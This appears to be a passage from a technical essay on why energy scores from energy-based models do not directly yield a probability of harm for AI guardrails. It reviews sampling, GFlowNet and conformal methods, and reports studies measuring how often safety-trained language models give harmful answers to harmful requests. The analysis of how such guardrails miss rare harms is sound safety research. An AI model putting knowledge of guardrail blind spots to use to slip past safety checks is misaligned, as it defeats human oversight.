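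Some models score the action and the outcome together, with a single partition function over all the pairs. Dai and Du (2026), in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, point out that one energy function can define both the joint distribution over pairs and the conditional distribution for a given action, and that only the partition function differs. In a joint model, the energy offsets between actions measure how common each action is. Suppose a robot takes the clear route across the kitchen half the time, with a 0.001 chance of harm, and steps over a sleeping dog one time in a thousand, with a 0.5 chance of harm. The probability of taking the action and causing harm is 0.0005 in both cases, so at β = 1 both harmful pairs can have an energy of 7.6, even though stepping over the dog is 500 times as likely to cause harm.

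### Fixing one energy

The offset disappears if the designer fixes the energy of one answer. LeCun and colleagues describe a face detector that does this. A network computes an energy for the answer "face", the answer "no face" always has the same energy, and the detector reports a face when the energy of "face" is lower. With only two answers, the gap between their energies is the log-odds of a face divided by β. Since one energy is fixed, a cut-off on the other is also a cut-off on the probability of a face. The same holds for harm if the safe weight is the same for every action, because the probability then depends only on the harm weight.

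Marín extends the idea to lists of options by giving the answer "none of these" an energy of zero for every input and the other options energies of zero or below. The model selects one of the other options only if at least one has an energy far enough below zero. In the released model, the required distance is about 1.17 for every list. This is a legitimate fixed cut-off on an energy, derived from choosing the most probable answer in a distribution that includes "none of these".

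The fixed zero makes the cut-off meaningful but does not make it accurate. Marín compared several versions of the model's final stage on lists that sometimes lacked a correct option. The version with the fixed zero made the right decision 69.7% of the time, compared with 69.6% for a version that learned its own score for "none of these". A version trained only on lists with a correct option scored 61.3%, so Marín credits most of the benefit to training on lists without one. In a separate test, Marín removed the correct department from the list and left similar ones in place. The released model still chose a wrong department with at least 90% confidence in 18.7% of these cases. A guardrail built this way would also need many examples of actions that did and did not cause harm, and whether such data can yield a safe cut-off is a separate question.

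### Energies have no fixed unit

Marín notes that fixing the zero point of the energy doesn't fix its scale. A change in β alone reversed the guardrail's verdict on the soup robot, and does so again between the third and fourth rows of the table. With C = 0.001, the verdict changes at β ≈ 1.38. Doubling every energy has the same effect as doubling β, so setting β to 1 doesn't avoid the problem.

Slides by LeCun and Huang, in *Loss Functions for Energy-Based Models*, state both freedoms in one formula. If a probability model never gives an outcome a probability of exactly zero, then

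E = constant − (1/β) log P

is an equivalent energy, for any constant and any positive β. All these energy functions have their minima in the same places.

If the only problem were an unknown β, a designer could try to estimate it. But some training methods leave no correct β to find. The hinge loss, a common choice, penalizes a model until the energy of the correct answer is below that of its closest rival by a margin m, and then stops. Suppose an action causes harm with probability p, which is less than one half, and the model has one energy for harm and one for no harm. Let d be the amount by which the energy of harm is higher. As long as d is between −m and m, the average loss is

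(1 − p)(m − d) + p(m + d)

This loss falls as d grows, because the first term shrinks faster than the second rises. Once d passes m, the harmless cases add nothing to the loss, and it rises again. The best gap is therefore m, whether harm occurs one time in three or one time in a million. With m = 1 and β = 1, the Gibbs formula gives both cases a probability of 0.27, and changing β still gives them equal probabilities. Under the negative log-likelihood, by contrast, the best gap at β = 1 is the logarithm of (1 − p)/p, which is 0.7 for one in three and 13.8 for one in a million.

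LeCun and colleagues write that losses such as the hinge produce energies whose differences cannot serve as likelihood ratios, but that this doesn't matter for a model that only has to choose. Dai and Du similarly warn that the sum of energies from models trained with a margin can still work as a search objective but doesn't describe a product of probabilities.

### One bad outcome or a thousand

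The last row of the table keeps the energies and β of the first row but has 1,000 harmful outcomes instead of one, because soup can spill on someone in many slightly different ways. Each harmful outcome has only 0.0067 times the weight of the safe outcome, but together they have 6.7 times its weight, so the probability of harm is 6.7/7.7, or 0.87. A system that plans around the single most compatible future would consider only the safe outcome and miss this risk.

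The 2006 tutorial by LeCun and colleagues describes two ways to handle hidden variables. When a detector has to find a face in a large photograph, the face's location is a hidden variable, and the system can either take the location with the lowest energy or add up the weights of all possible locations. The two methods give the same result in the limit of infinite β, where the lowest energy dominates the sum. Taking the minimum is a sensible way to locate one face, but calculating a probability of harm requires the sum.

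Counting can also mislead in the other direction. Suppose one model treats "the soup scalds someone" as a single outcome with energy 5, and a more detailed model splits it into 1,000 equally likely versions. To keep the total weight the same, each version must have an energy of 5 + log 1,000, or about 11.9. A cut-off at K = 8 would block the action under the first model and allow it under the second, although the probability of harm is 0.0067 in both.

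### What a correct cut-off would compare

A designer could try to repair the rule step by step. Comparing the lowest harmful energy with the lowest safe energy removes the offset. Replacing each minimum by a quantity that takes account of every outcome in its group deals with the counting. Physicists call this quantity the free energy:

F_H = −(1/β) log Z_H and F_S = −(1/β) log Z_S

The rule that matches a limit of C on the probability is then

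reject a if F_H(a) − F_S(a) < (1/β) log((1 − C)/C)

With C = 0.001 and β = 1, the free energy of harm must be at least 6.9 higher than that of safety. But β(F_S − F_H) is the log-odds of harm, so this is the original limit on probability in different notation. The designer still has to compute or estimate both sums.

Some energy functions can't be converted into probabilities because their weights add up to infinity. LeCun and Huang show two models of the function Y = X². In one, the energy rises with the square of the error, which corresponds to a bell curve. In the other, the energy levels off when the error is large. Both models give the same answers, but the second can't be converted if Y has an unlimited range. In a model of consequences with the same defect, infinitely many far-fetched harmless outcomes could give an infinite safe weight. If the harm weight were finite, the probability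 of harm would then be zero, however low the harmful energies were. If both weights were infinite, the formula would give no value.

### A density is not a probability

When outcomes are continuous, a properly normalized model gives each outcome a density, which is a probability per unit of whatever quantity describes the outcome, so even this model doesn't directly give the probability that a guardrail needs. Suppose the robot carries its soup past a seated person, and harm means that the pot comes within 1 centimeter of them. For clearances that small, the model's density is 0.2 per meter, which is the same as 0.002 per centimeter or 0.0002 per millimeter. A rule that rejects the action if the density of a harmful outcome exceeds 0.001 would block it when the software works in meters or centimeters and allow it when the software works in millimeters.

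The probability of harm is the density multiplied by the width of the harmful range:

0.2 × 0.01 = 0.002 × 1 = 0.0002 × 10 = 0.002

In every unit the action carries twice the permitted risk. (Switching from meters to millimeters adds log 1,000, about 6.9, to every energy at β = 1. It is another offset, and this time an engineer can introduce it by editing a configuration file.)

Other changes of description can change how the energies rank outcomes, as well as shift them. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives a central place to the change-of-variables formula, which describes how a density changes when the same outcomes are described by a different quantity. The density falls where the new quantity stretches the range and rises where it compresses it. For example, suppose a cart's speed is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2 meters per second, so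 its density is 0.5 throughout, and its stopping distance in meters is the square of its speed. The density of the stopping distance is then 20 times as high at a speed of 0.1 meters per second as at a speed of 2. A model of speeds gives all these outcomes the same density, and a model of stopping distances gives the slow ones a higher density, even though the two models assign the same probability to every event. Both put the chance of a speed above 1 meter per second, which is the same event as a stopping distance above 1 meter, at one half.

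A guardrail therefore needs the total probability of the harmful outcomes. The density at the worst or most likely harmful point can't replace this total, so for continuous outcomes Z_H(a) has to be an integral over the whole harmful set.

### Combining separately built models

LeCun and colleagues point out in their tutorial that energies have arbitrary units, so separately trained energy-based models may not have compatible scales when their outputs are used together. They conclude that, although designers can adjust the scales in several ways, the only consistent one is to turn the energies of all possible outputs into a normalized probability distribution. This applies directly to a guardrail that draws on several theories.

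How much the arbitrary units matter depends on the operation. Dai and Du explain that adding two energy functions finds outcomes that are likely under both models, and that added constants don't change the result, though relative scales do. A planner can, for example, add an energy for reaching the goal to one for avoiding obstacles. Added constants do affect an average. When Dai and Du added the unnormalized weights of two models that should have counted equally, the broader model got 72% of the total because its partition function was larger. A guardrail that averages over theories without normalizing them goes wrong for the same reason.

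LeCun and Huang list the lack of simple compositionality as the one drawback of energy-based models, and answer that it doesn't matter if engineers train the whole system together. That answer is reasonable for a system with one builder, but it doesn't suit a guardrail that has to check somebody else's agent.

### What energies are enough for

Energies still work for choosing between answers. In his 2006 slides, LeCun lists questions about a photograph in order of difficulty: which category fits best, whether it looks more like a car or an airplane, and what the probability is that it shows an animal. He advises training a machine to answer the simplest question that meets the need. Energies are sufficient for the first two questions, because they only compare answers to the same input and any offset cancels, but a guardrail has to answer the third.

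*Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers* (Gladstone, Nanduru and colleagues, 2025) makes the modern case for energy-based models. The model assigns an energy to each pairing of a context with a candidate prediction. It starts from a random guess and moves it in the direction that lowers the energy. It can also produce several candidates and keep the one with the lowest energy. On language tasks, this extra computation improved the model's predictions by up to 29%, while a standard transformer couldn't improve its prediction of an individual word by computing for longer.

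Gladstone and colleagues argue that most applications need only relative likelihoods, and that dropping normalization makes problems with many continuous variables far more tractable. They also point out that real data often occupy a very thin slice of the space of possible values. A model that fitted such data perfectly would need infinite density on the slice and zero elsewhere, leaving the search no usable slope to follow. This is a good argument against insisting on densities but a weaker one against event probabilities, because the chance that someone gets scalded is a number between 0 and 1 however thin the slice is.

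Their example of a use for relative scores is the reward model, which rates a chatbot's possible answers so that the system can pick the best. That works for answers to the same prompt. But a company that used one fixed cut-off on the reward to block bad answers to all prompts would face the offset problem. A model that learns from comparisons between answers to the same prompt can add any constant to all the scores for that prompt without changing those comparisons.

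Dai and Du emphasize a different benefit, the ability to reuse energies in new combinations. If a scene has five properties with ten possible values each, separate models need to cover only 50 cases, while a single model would need examples from enough of the 100,000 combinations. This reduction depends on the properties being independent in the right way and on each model being accurate where the combined model assigns high probability. Even with these conditions, reuse is a considerable advantage for planning around new obstacles.

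It is easy to go from choosing an action to estimating its risk without noticing. Ranking actions by energy is legitimate if the action is itself the answer that the model scores, as when a robot picks a direction to steer. But if the model scores the consequences of each action separately, every action is a new context with its own offset. Suppose one action has harm at energy 5 and safety at 0, while another has both at 6. Ranking them by the energy of harm makes the second look safer, but its probability of harm is 0.5, against 0.0067 for the first. So comparing the raw energies of harm isn't a reliable way to pick the safest action, let alone to decide whether it is safe enough.

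In practice, energies sometimes carry absolute information that their training didn't require. Gladstone and colleagues found that, across contexts, easily predicted words such as "the" and "but" ended up with lower energies than harder ones such as "fox". Their training method uses only the slope of the energy, so it would have worked equally well with any constant added for each context. Marín says similar successes elsewhere depend on regularities that training happens to produce. Such regularities could be useful on ordinary data, but a guardrail would have to rely on them for unusual actions, where nobody has checked them.

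LeCun's argument about answers that a search never reaches is harder to apply to a guardrail. LeCun writes in the slides that misleadingly low energies for far-away answers do no harm if the search never finds them, though they would distort a normalized model. Training can therefore concentrate on the wrong answers that the search is likely to pick, which saves a great deal of work for a planner. But a guardrail depends on the energies of outcomes that the planner isn't looking for, including accidents that are much less compatible with the situation than the expected result. If training has never shaped those energies, the harm weight will be wrong, and so will the probability.

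## Can energies be turned into a probability of harm, and at what cost?

The probability of harm depends only on the ratio of the harm weight to the safe weight, Z_H(a)/Z_S(a), so a guardrail can use an estimate of this ratio, or of its logarithm (the log-odds of harm), without computing the partition function Z. *A unifying view of contrastive learning, importance sampling, and bridge sampling* (Martino, 2026) reviews several ways to estimate such weights, including one that finds the ratio of two weights without knowing either.

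### Two terms or 10^47

If a model gives energies directly to "harm" and "no harm" for each action, each weight is a single term. With E_1 for harm, E_0 for no harm and β = 1,

P(H = 1 | a) = 1 / (1 + exp(E_1 − E_0))

A gap of 7.5 gives a probability of 0.00055, and the work is done.

The probability of harm becomes hard to compute when the model gives energies to whole futures and harm is a property of the whole future, such as whether the soup scalds anyone at any point. The harm weight is then a sum over every future that contains a scald, and the number of possible futures can be very large. GPT-2 Small, an early language model, picks each token (a word or piece of a word) from a list of 50,257, so there are about 10^47 possible texts of only ten tokens (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026, *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*).

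Language models also show that normalization is only part of the problem. The probabilities of the next token sum to 1 at each step, so the probabilities of all complete texts do too. Dai and Du count these models as energy-based, with the negative log-probability as the energy, which makes Z equal to 1. But nobody can add up the probabilities of all the harmful texts. Finding the exact probability that a partial text ends in harm would require averaging that probability over every possible next token, then over every token that could follow each of those, and so on to the end of the text.

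A language model can at least produce independent samples quickly, along with the exact probability of each. A general energy function provides neither. The standard way to sample from one is Markov chain Monte Carlo, which starts from some outcome, proposes small random changes, and is more likely to accept those that lower the energy. Only energy differences matter, so Z cancels. After enough steps the outcomes appear with the right frequencies, but the number of steps needed can be very large. Jain, Deleu and colleagues (2023), in *GFlowNets for AI-Driven Scientific Discovery*, warn that when the likely outcomes form small clusters far apart, a chain can take exponentially longer to visit them all. A designer who chooses energies over a step-by-step model has to run such a chain before estimating any probability of harm.

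### Counting harmful futures

Plain sampling has two steps: draw n futures from the model, then divide the number of harmful ones by n. If the true probability is p, the typical error as a fraction of p is

√((1 − p) / (np))

With p = 0.0001 and a million futures, we expect 100 harmful ones, give or take 10, which is a relative error of 10%.

A guardrail often needs fewer samples, because it only has to establish that the risk is below C. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses a classical formula to bound the risk. If all n sampled futures are harmless, the risk is at most 1 − 0.025^(1/n) with 95% confidence.

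| Probability | Futures needed to measure it within 10% | Futures, all harmless, needed to show the risk is lower |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 370 |
| 0.001 | 100,000 | 3,700 |
| 0.0001 | 1 million | 37,000 |
| One in a billion | 100 billion | 3.7 billion |

So at C = 0.001 the guardrail would have to simulate about 3,700 futures and find them all harmless before approving a single action. That may be practical for a consequential decision, but hardly for every step a robot takes. The guardrail also needs more simulations as the risk approaches the threshold. If the true risk is 0.0005, there is an 84% chance that at least one of the 3,700 futures is harmful, and the guardrail must then either simulate more or reject an acceptable action. The limit of one in 10 billion per action, from the earlier example of a system that takes a million actions a year, would require 37 billion harmless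 futures.

### Sampling accidents on purpose

Importance sampling estimates the probability of harm by drawing futures from a second distribution, called the proposal, which the designer chooses so that harmful futures occur more often than under the original model. To correct for this, each harmful future gets a weight equal to its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the proposal. Harmless futures count as zero, and the average over all draws is the estimate.

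Suppose the true probability of harm is 0.0001, and the proposal produces harmful futures half the time without changing their relative frequencies. Each harmful future then has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. Half of the draws are harmful and the rest count as zero, so the average is 0.0001. Reaching a 10% error now takes a hundred draws instead of a million.

The method also works for energies. If exp(−βE) replaces the original probability, the average estimates Z_H. A second run that counts only harmless futures estimates Z_S, and the designer divides one by the other.

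A proposal may rarely sample one of the ways harm can happen, and most estimates will then be too low. Suppose the soup can scald someone because the robot slips (probability 0.0002) or because a child runs into it (0.0018). The total risk is 0.002, twice the limit. The designer, thinking of wet floors, builds a proposal in which the robot slips in half of the futures but a child runs into it only once in 100,000. The designer then makes many estimates, each from 1,000 draws. About 99% of them contain no collision and come out near 0.0002. In the other 1%, a single collision with a weight of 0.0018/0.00001 = 180 raises the estimate to about 0.18. The estimates average 0.002, the true risk, but about 99% of the time the guardrail wrongly allows the action, and nothing in the sample shows the error.

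Yang and colleagues call this under-coverage. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) state that the proposal must at least give some probability to everything the original model could produce, which they ensure by mixing some of the original model into the proposal. But that probability can still be far too small, as the example of the child in the kitchen shows.

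A sum over only the futures a sampler has found is always too low. Missing harmless futures makes the safe weight too small and the guardrail stricter than necessary, while missing harmful ones makes the harm weight too small, so the guardrail permits too much. The sampler is more likely to miss harmful futures because they are rarer. Martino shows that reverse importance sampling, which draws samples from the model itself and averages the inverse of their weights, instead overestimates Z on average. This bias makes the guardrail stricter if it affects the harm weight, but dangerous if it affects the safe weight.

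### Approaching harm in stages

When no single proposal is good enough, the designer can get there gradually. Neal (1998), in *Annealed Importance Sampling*, introduced a method for outcomes that form isolated clusters. It uses a series of distributions that starts with an easy one and ends with the one of interest:

1. Draw an outcome from the easy distribution.
2. Divide its weight under the next distribution by its weight under the current one, and record the result.
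3. Change the outcome with a few Markov chain steps suited to the new distribution.
4. Repeat to the end of the series, and multiply the recorded numbers together.

The average of these products over many runs estimates the last distribution's total weight divided by the first one's. If the first distribution covers all the model's futures and the last covers only the harmful ones, this ratio is Z_H/(Z_H + Z_S), the probability of harm. If even ordinary futures are hard to sample, the designer can start at β = 0, where every outcome has weight 1 and Z is the number of outcomes (three, in the original soup example).

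*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) adapts a related method, multilevel splitting, to language models. The method breaks one rare event into a chain of more common ones. For example, the pot might come within a meter of someone in one future out of ten, within 30 centimeters in a tenth of those, within 10 centimeters in a tenth of those, and scald the person in a tenth of what remains. The probability of a scald is the product of these four fractions, 0.0001. At each stage the procedure discards the futures that fell short, copies the others, and varies the copies. If the futures at each stage are independent, measuring each fraction with 3,600 futures gives an overall error of about 10%. This takes 14,400 futures in total instead of a million.

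This requires a score that rises as harm gets closer. Yang and colleagues point out that with language models, harm may be only a yes-or-no fact, such as whether an agent's combination of commands deleted important data. A text that is one command away from disaster can look like any other. One could train a model to score how close a text is to harm, but if the harm happens once in a billion runs, a billion runs would provide only about one example to learn from.

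### Bridges and classifiers

Bridge sampling estimates the ratio of two distributions' partition functions by drawing samples from both and measuring how well each one's samples fit the other. One version, which physicists know as Bennett's acceptance-ratio method, calculates the probability of accepting a hypothetical move of each sample to the other distribution. This probability is 1 if the sample's weight there is at least as large as its weight under its own distribution, and otherwise it is the new weight divided by the old. The ratio Z_1/Z_0 is the average acceptance rate for moves from distribution 0 to distribution 1, divided by the average rate for moves back. If these rates are 2% and 40%, then Z_1/Z_0 = 0.02/0.4 = 0.05.

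This method can't be applied directly to Z_H and Z_S. No future is both harmful and harmless, so every switch would fail and the formula would give 0/0. Comparing the harmful futures with all futures doesn't help either, because a switch into the harmful set succeeds only if the future is harmful and a switch back always succeeds, which reduces the method to plain sampling. The designer needs a third distribution that overlaps with both sets, and finding one is about as hard as finding a good proposal. *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2020) describes one solution for rocket designs and autonomous navigation, where a graded measure of danger and its slope can steer the search.

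Noise-contrastive estimation estimates Z by training a classifier to distinguish real observations from artificial ones drawn from a known noise distribution. Z is one of the classifier's adjustable parameters. Suppose the training data contain equal numbers of real and artificial observations, and that at some point the model's weight exp(−E) is 0.02 and the noise density is 0.01. Two thirds of the observations near that point should be real if Z is 1, but only half if Z is 2. Training adjusts Z to fit the mix of real and artificial observations across all the data.

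Martino shows that, for a fixed energy function, noise-contrastive estimation gives the same estimate of Z as the best form of bridge sampling, so a designer can't avoid the weaknesses of one by switching to the other. Noise-contrastive estimation also needs real observations from the distribution whose Z is being estimated. Each new action has its own Z, and there are no such observations for an action that nobody has taken.

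### Very small probabilities in language models

Most recent work on estimating rare harms concerns language models, where researchers can check an estimate against a large number of plain samples. Angell and colleagues tested five safety-trained models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it gave only its most predictable answer to each. When it gave 10,000 random answers to each request, 74% of the requests received at least one harmful answer.

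Angell and colleagues estimated these probabilities by shifting each model's internal activations to make unsafe versions of it, which they used as proposals. The estimates matched those from plain sampling but used 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 were enough for probabilities around 0.0001. Each model needed only one proposal for all the requests, which is encouraging for a guardrail that has to check many actions quickly.

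Rewording a request can greatly change the estimated probability of harm, even when the new wording isn't meant to trick the model. For a question about how to spread xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 0.19. A guardrail therefore can't reuse an estimate from a case that merely looks similar. Angell and colleagues caution that they used another language model to judge which answers were harmful, and such judges make mistakes.

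Yang and colleagues estimated the probabilities of even rarer events. They adjusted a model's own weights to produce a proposal, and tested the method on more than 300 events with probabilities down to one in a billion. They could check the answers most reliably when the event was the appearance of a particular token. For such events rarer than one in 10 million, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even counting the training of the proposal. Once the proposal was trained, 128 samples on GPT-2 Small typically gave an estimate within a factor of about 16 of the true probability in 95% of repeated runs. That is accurate enough for a guardrail with C = 0.001 to recognize a risk of one in 10 million as acceptable. The main obstacle is that training a new proposal for every action would take too long.

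For comparison, Yang and colleagues tried a Markov chain method that makes small local changes to a text. It found no examples of events with probabilities below about one in 100,000. Parulekar and Liu tested methods that search for inputs leading a small model to produce a chosen token. For the rarest tokens, these methods also often found nothing, and they returned an estimate of zero. In the same experiments, a method that tended to overestimate did better when the scoring heavily penalized underestimates. Parulekar and Liu suggest that such a method may be preferable for audits of catastrophic risks, and the same reasoning applies to a guardrail.

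Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model and periodically shift sampling effort toward unfinished texts that seem more likely to end in the rare event. This avoids training a proposal, but the gain presumably depends on harmful texts showing early signs of how they will end.

All of these methods produce estimates, which can be too high or too low. Nazeri and colleagues instead compute a guaranteed lower bound. They treat the possible answers to a prompt as a tree that branches at every token, and search the branches that look most likely to lead to harm. Once a partial answer is harmful, every continuation of it counts as harmful, so they add the partial answer's whole probability to the total. The total can never exceed the true probability, however many harmful answers the search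 misses.

In one test, Phi-4 was asked for the ingredients of an explosive, with harm defined by a list of forbidden words and a budget of 1,000 tokens. Plain sampling found no harmful answers, but the tree search proved that the probability of one was at least 2.27 × 10^−14. For Llama 3.2 3B and a similar request, the lower bound was 4.25 × 10^−7. The search also found an improbable token after which the model went on to answer harmfully, the kind of cluster that plain sampling misses.

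A guardrail, however, needs an upper bound, because a lower bound above C would justify rejecting an action but no lower bound can justify allowing one. Plain sampling gave upper bounds of 0.264 and 0.052 in these two tests, far above a threshold of 0.001. Much of that gap is due to the small number of answers sampled, since the formula gives 0.264 after just 12 harmless answers. In principle, the tree search could also provide an upper bound, one that holds with certainty, by adding up the probabilities of complete harmless answers and subtracting the total from 1. To get that bound below 0.001, it would have to list harmless answers that together account for more than 99.9% of the probability, which is feasible only for a model that nearly always gives one of a few replies.

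### Training a network to do the sum

The methods so far repeat all or nearly all of their computation for each new question. Amortized inference avoids this by doing most of the computation during training. Bengio's group developed generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, for this purpose. In *GFlowNet Foundations* (2021), Bengio, Lahlou and colleagues show how such a network can turn an energy function into a sampler that builds each outcome step by step and produces it with probability proportional to exp(−E).

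The name comes from an analogy with water in pipes. Each outcome receives a flow equal to its weight, and inflow must equal outflow at every junction. In the soup example at β = 1, the outcomes "spills" and "scalds" have weights of 0.04979 and 0.00248. If both come after a junction where the robot stumbles, the flow into that junction must be their sum, 0.05227. Adding 0.36788 for the soup arriving safely gives 0.42015 at the source, which is Z. (*Particle GFlowNets* (2026) contains a proof that this also holds for a version that can fill in the parts of an outcome in any order.) The probability of stumbling is 0.05227/0.42015 = 0.124, the probability of a scald after stumbling is 0.00248/0.05227 = 0.047, and their product is 0.0059, the same as before.

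This is a roundabout way to add three numbers when there are only three outcomes, but it helps a great deal with 10^47, because training only has to correct mismatches at individual junctions and never adds up all the outcomes. Bengio, Lahlou and colleagues also describe conditional versions that estimate free energies for subsets of the outcomes. A designer could use such a network to estimate the flow through the harmful futures and through the harmless ones, then take the ratio.

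For the guardrail in the Bayesian-oracle paper, the outcomes are theories, and each theory's weight is its prior times its likelihood. After training, the network samples theories in proportion to their posterior probabilities without computing the sum over all theories. But if the theories are energy functions, each likelihood still needs its own partition function. Martino describes such posteriors as doubly intractable, and the designer has to deal with both the sum over theories and the partition function of each theory.

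GFlowNets can also miss clusters. Unlike a Markov chain, they can generalize, so a network that has found several clusters may infer where others are likely to be. But Bengio, Lahlou and colleagues acknowledge that if the clusters share no structure, training becomes as intractable as the sampling it replaces. The worst case is an accident that resembles no other. The choice of training examples also matters. According to *One Proposal for Every Margin* (2026), a GFlowNet that learns from its own samples follows, on average, the gradient of the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence. This measure averages the network's errors over the outcomes the network produces, so a cluster it never produces contributes nothing to the correction. GFlowNets can also learn from examples from other sources, so a designer could include every known type of accident.

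Bengio and colleagues write in their Scientist AI paper that their training objective has a single best solution, and that more computing power should bring the network closer to it. This is attractive for a safety system, but it doesn't establish how close a particular network has come. With a guardrail set at C = 0.001, an error of even a thousandth in the estimated probability may change whether an action is blocked.

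### Predicting harm directly

A designer can also avoid modelling futures and instead train a network to predict directly whether an action will cause harm. The network outputs a probability q of harm for each action, and training penalizes it with the log loss, which is −log q if harm occurred and −log(1 − q) if it did not. If actions of a certain kind cause harm with probability p, the average penalty is lowest at q = p. The network is still trivially an energy model, with one energy for harm and one for no harm, so its partition function has two terms. The designer never has to compute the sum over futures, because each labelled example is already a draw from the possible futures and training averages over these draws.

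This way, the check takes only one pass through the network per action. But rare events are still a problem during training. At a probability of 0.0001, a million examples contain about 100 harms, spread over many different kinds of action. The log loss also penalizes errors in small probabilities only slightly. If the true risk is 0.001 and the network outputs 0.0001, the average penalty is only 0.0014 higher than with the right answer. If such actions make up 1% of the training data, correcting this tenfold underestimate improves the overall loss by 0.000014, which a developer watching the loss curve would not notice.

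A yes-or-no predictor is also less flexible than a model of whole futures. With the model, a designer can use the same sample of 3,700 futures to see how often the soup scalds someone, ruins the floor or blocks a fire exit. The predictor needs new labels and more training for each new definition of harm. It doesn't produce the examples of what might go wrong that Nazeri and colleagues propose using to retrain the model. It also has no separate theories, so a guardrail can't compare C with the most pessimistic plausible theory.

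The two approaches can be combined. A designer with a good model of futures could use importance sampling to generate thousands of accidents, train the yes-or-no predictor on them, and put the importance weights into the log loss so that the probabilities come out right. The slow sampling then happens only once, and the guardrail keeps its fast check. But the predictor will miss the same dangers as the proposal. If the designer forgot about the child in the kitchen, the predictor will be trained on thousands of slips, and its probability of harm will depend mainly on whether the floor is wet.

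## Can labelled data fix a safe cut-off for an energy score?

A designer who can't compute a partition function can still learn which energies are dangerous from a robot's log, if it lists the energy the model gave to harm before each action and whether harm followed. The designer doesn't need to know the zero or the unit of the scale, just as a nurse with an unmarked thermometer could learn from past patients which readings mean a fever. This is the strongest objection to the claim that a fixed limit on the probability of harm needs normalized probabilities, because this method works for any score.

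### From scores to frequencies

Suppose the log covers 40,000 actions, sorted by the energy of the most compatible harmful outcome and split into four equal groups. A lower energy should mean more danger.

| Energy of harm | Actions | Harms | Observed frequency | After isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10,000 | 2 | 0.0002 | 0.00015 |
| 8 | 10,000 | 1 | 0.0001 | 0.00015 |
| 6 | 10,000 | 6 | 0.0006 | 0.0006 |
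| 4 | 10,000 | 30 | 0.0030 | 0.0030 |

Isotonic regression finds the best-fitting curve that never falls as the danger score rises. The first two rows are in the wrong order, since the group at energy 8 had fewer harms than the group at 10. The method merges them into one group with 3 harms in 20,000 actions, a frequency of 0.00015. The other rows are in order, so their frequencies stay the same. With C = 0.001, the cut-off K should be between 4 and 6.

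Platt scaling assumes a particular shape for the curve:

P(H = 1) = 1 / (1 + exp(A × energy + B))

Platt scaling sets A and B to the values that give the lowest log loss on the labelled cases. Here they are about 0.64 and 3.3, so the curve crosses 0.001 at an energy of about 5.6. Platt scaling needs less data than isotonic regression because it fits only two numbers, but its probabilities will be wrong if the true curve has a different shape.

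The Gibbs formula for two outcomes gives the same curve, with A as the inverse temperature β and B set by the energy of the safe outcome. Fitting the curve to labelled data therefore gives the energies the unit and zero they lack. But the fit sets one zero for all actions, while the offset in a trained model can differ between actions. If it does, actions with very different risks can have the same energy, and the curve gives only their average risk.

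With labelled data, a designer can avoid summing over all possible futures. The guardrail still relies on a normalized probability, because the fitted curve gives a probability p of harm and 1 − p of no harm, and the guardrail compares p with the limit C. The energies now only sort the actions, and the probabilities come from counting harmful and harmless cases in the labelled data.

### A cut-off with a guarantee

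Neither kind of curve comes with a promise about the next action. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, offer one that holds for any score and any finite amount of data. Their method needs a setting λ that makes the system more cautious as it rises. For the guardrail, λ can be the cut-off K, because raising K rejects more actions. Each labelled case i has a loss L_i(λ), which here is 1 if the guardrail would have allowed a harmful action and 0 otherwise. The designer picks a target rate r and uses the least cautious setting for which

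(L_1(λ) + … + L_n(λ) + B) / (n + 1) ≤ r

B is the largest possible loss, in this case 1. If λ̂ is the chosen setting, the guarantee for the next case is

E[L_{n+1}(λ̂)] ≤ r

where E means the average. The proof imagines that the next case has already joined the other n. If all n + 1 cases come from the same source, the new one is equally likely to be any of them, so its average loss is the average over the whole collection. Nobody knows the new case's loss yet, so the formula assumes the worst and puts in B.

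The conditions are fairly mild. The loss must never rise when the system becomes more cautious, and the most cautious setting must always meet the target, which it does if it blocks everything. There is also a technical condition on jumps in the loss. The cases must be exchangeable, which means that shuffling their order would not change how probable the data are. As *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) states, any trained model behind the loss has to stay fixed. The energies don't have to be normalized, and the guarantee holds even if they are useless as a score, though the system then blocks more.

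In one of the tests by Angelopoulos and colleagues, the method kept the average loss just below the target. A model marked growths in images of the gut, and the loss was the fraction of the growth that it missed. With 1,000 labelled images and a target of 0.1, the average loss over 1,000 random splits of the data was 0.0987.

But with r = 0.001, the method sets K low enough to allow every action in the robot's log, including the group at energy 4, which caused harm three times as often as C permits. The method accepts a cut-off if the number of harms it lets through, plus one, is at most 0.001 of 40,001. This cut-off passes because the log contains 39 harms, and 40/40,001 is just under 0.001. The guarantee still holds, because it limits how often the next action is both harmful and allowed, averaged over all the actions the robot might propose, whereas Bengio's rule limits the risk of each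 action.

Limiting the share of harmful actions among those the guardrail allows would be closer to what a user expects. But that share can rise when the guardrail becomes stricter, if the extra blocks fall mostly on harmless actions, and Angelopoulos and colleagues show that their method can then miss its target by almost any amount. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, handle losses that can rise in this way by starting from the most cautious setting and relaxing it only as long as the estimated loss stays within the target. They used this method to filter false claims out of a chatbot's medical answers, and the share of false claims among those kept stayed at or below every target tested. Their bound is looser by an extra term, which grows with how sharply the loss can change and how much the chosen setting depends on any single labelled case.

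### Energies as a test of familiarity

Engineers already use data to set energy cut-offs for detecting inputs unlike anything in a classifier's training data. They use the input's free energy, which for β = 1 is −log Z(x), where Z(x) is the partition function over the classifier's possible labels. Normalization divides by Z(x), so the resulting probabilities no longer contain this information. Free energy tends to be low for familiar inputs and high for unfamiliar ones. Engineers commonly choose the cut-off that accepts 95% of familiar data.

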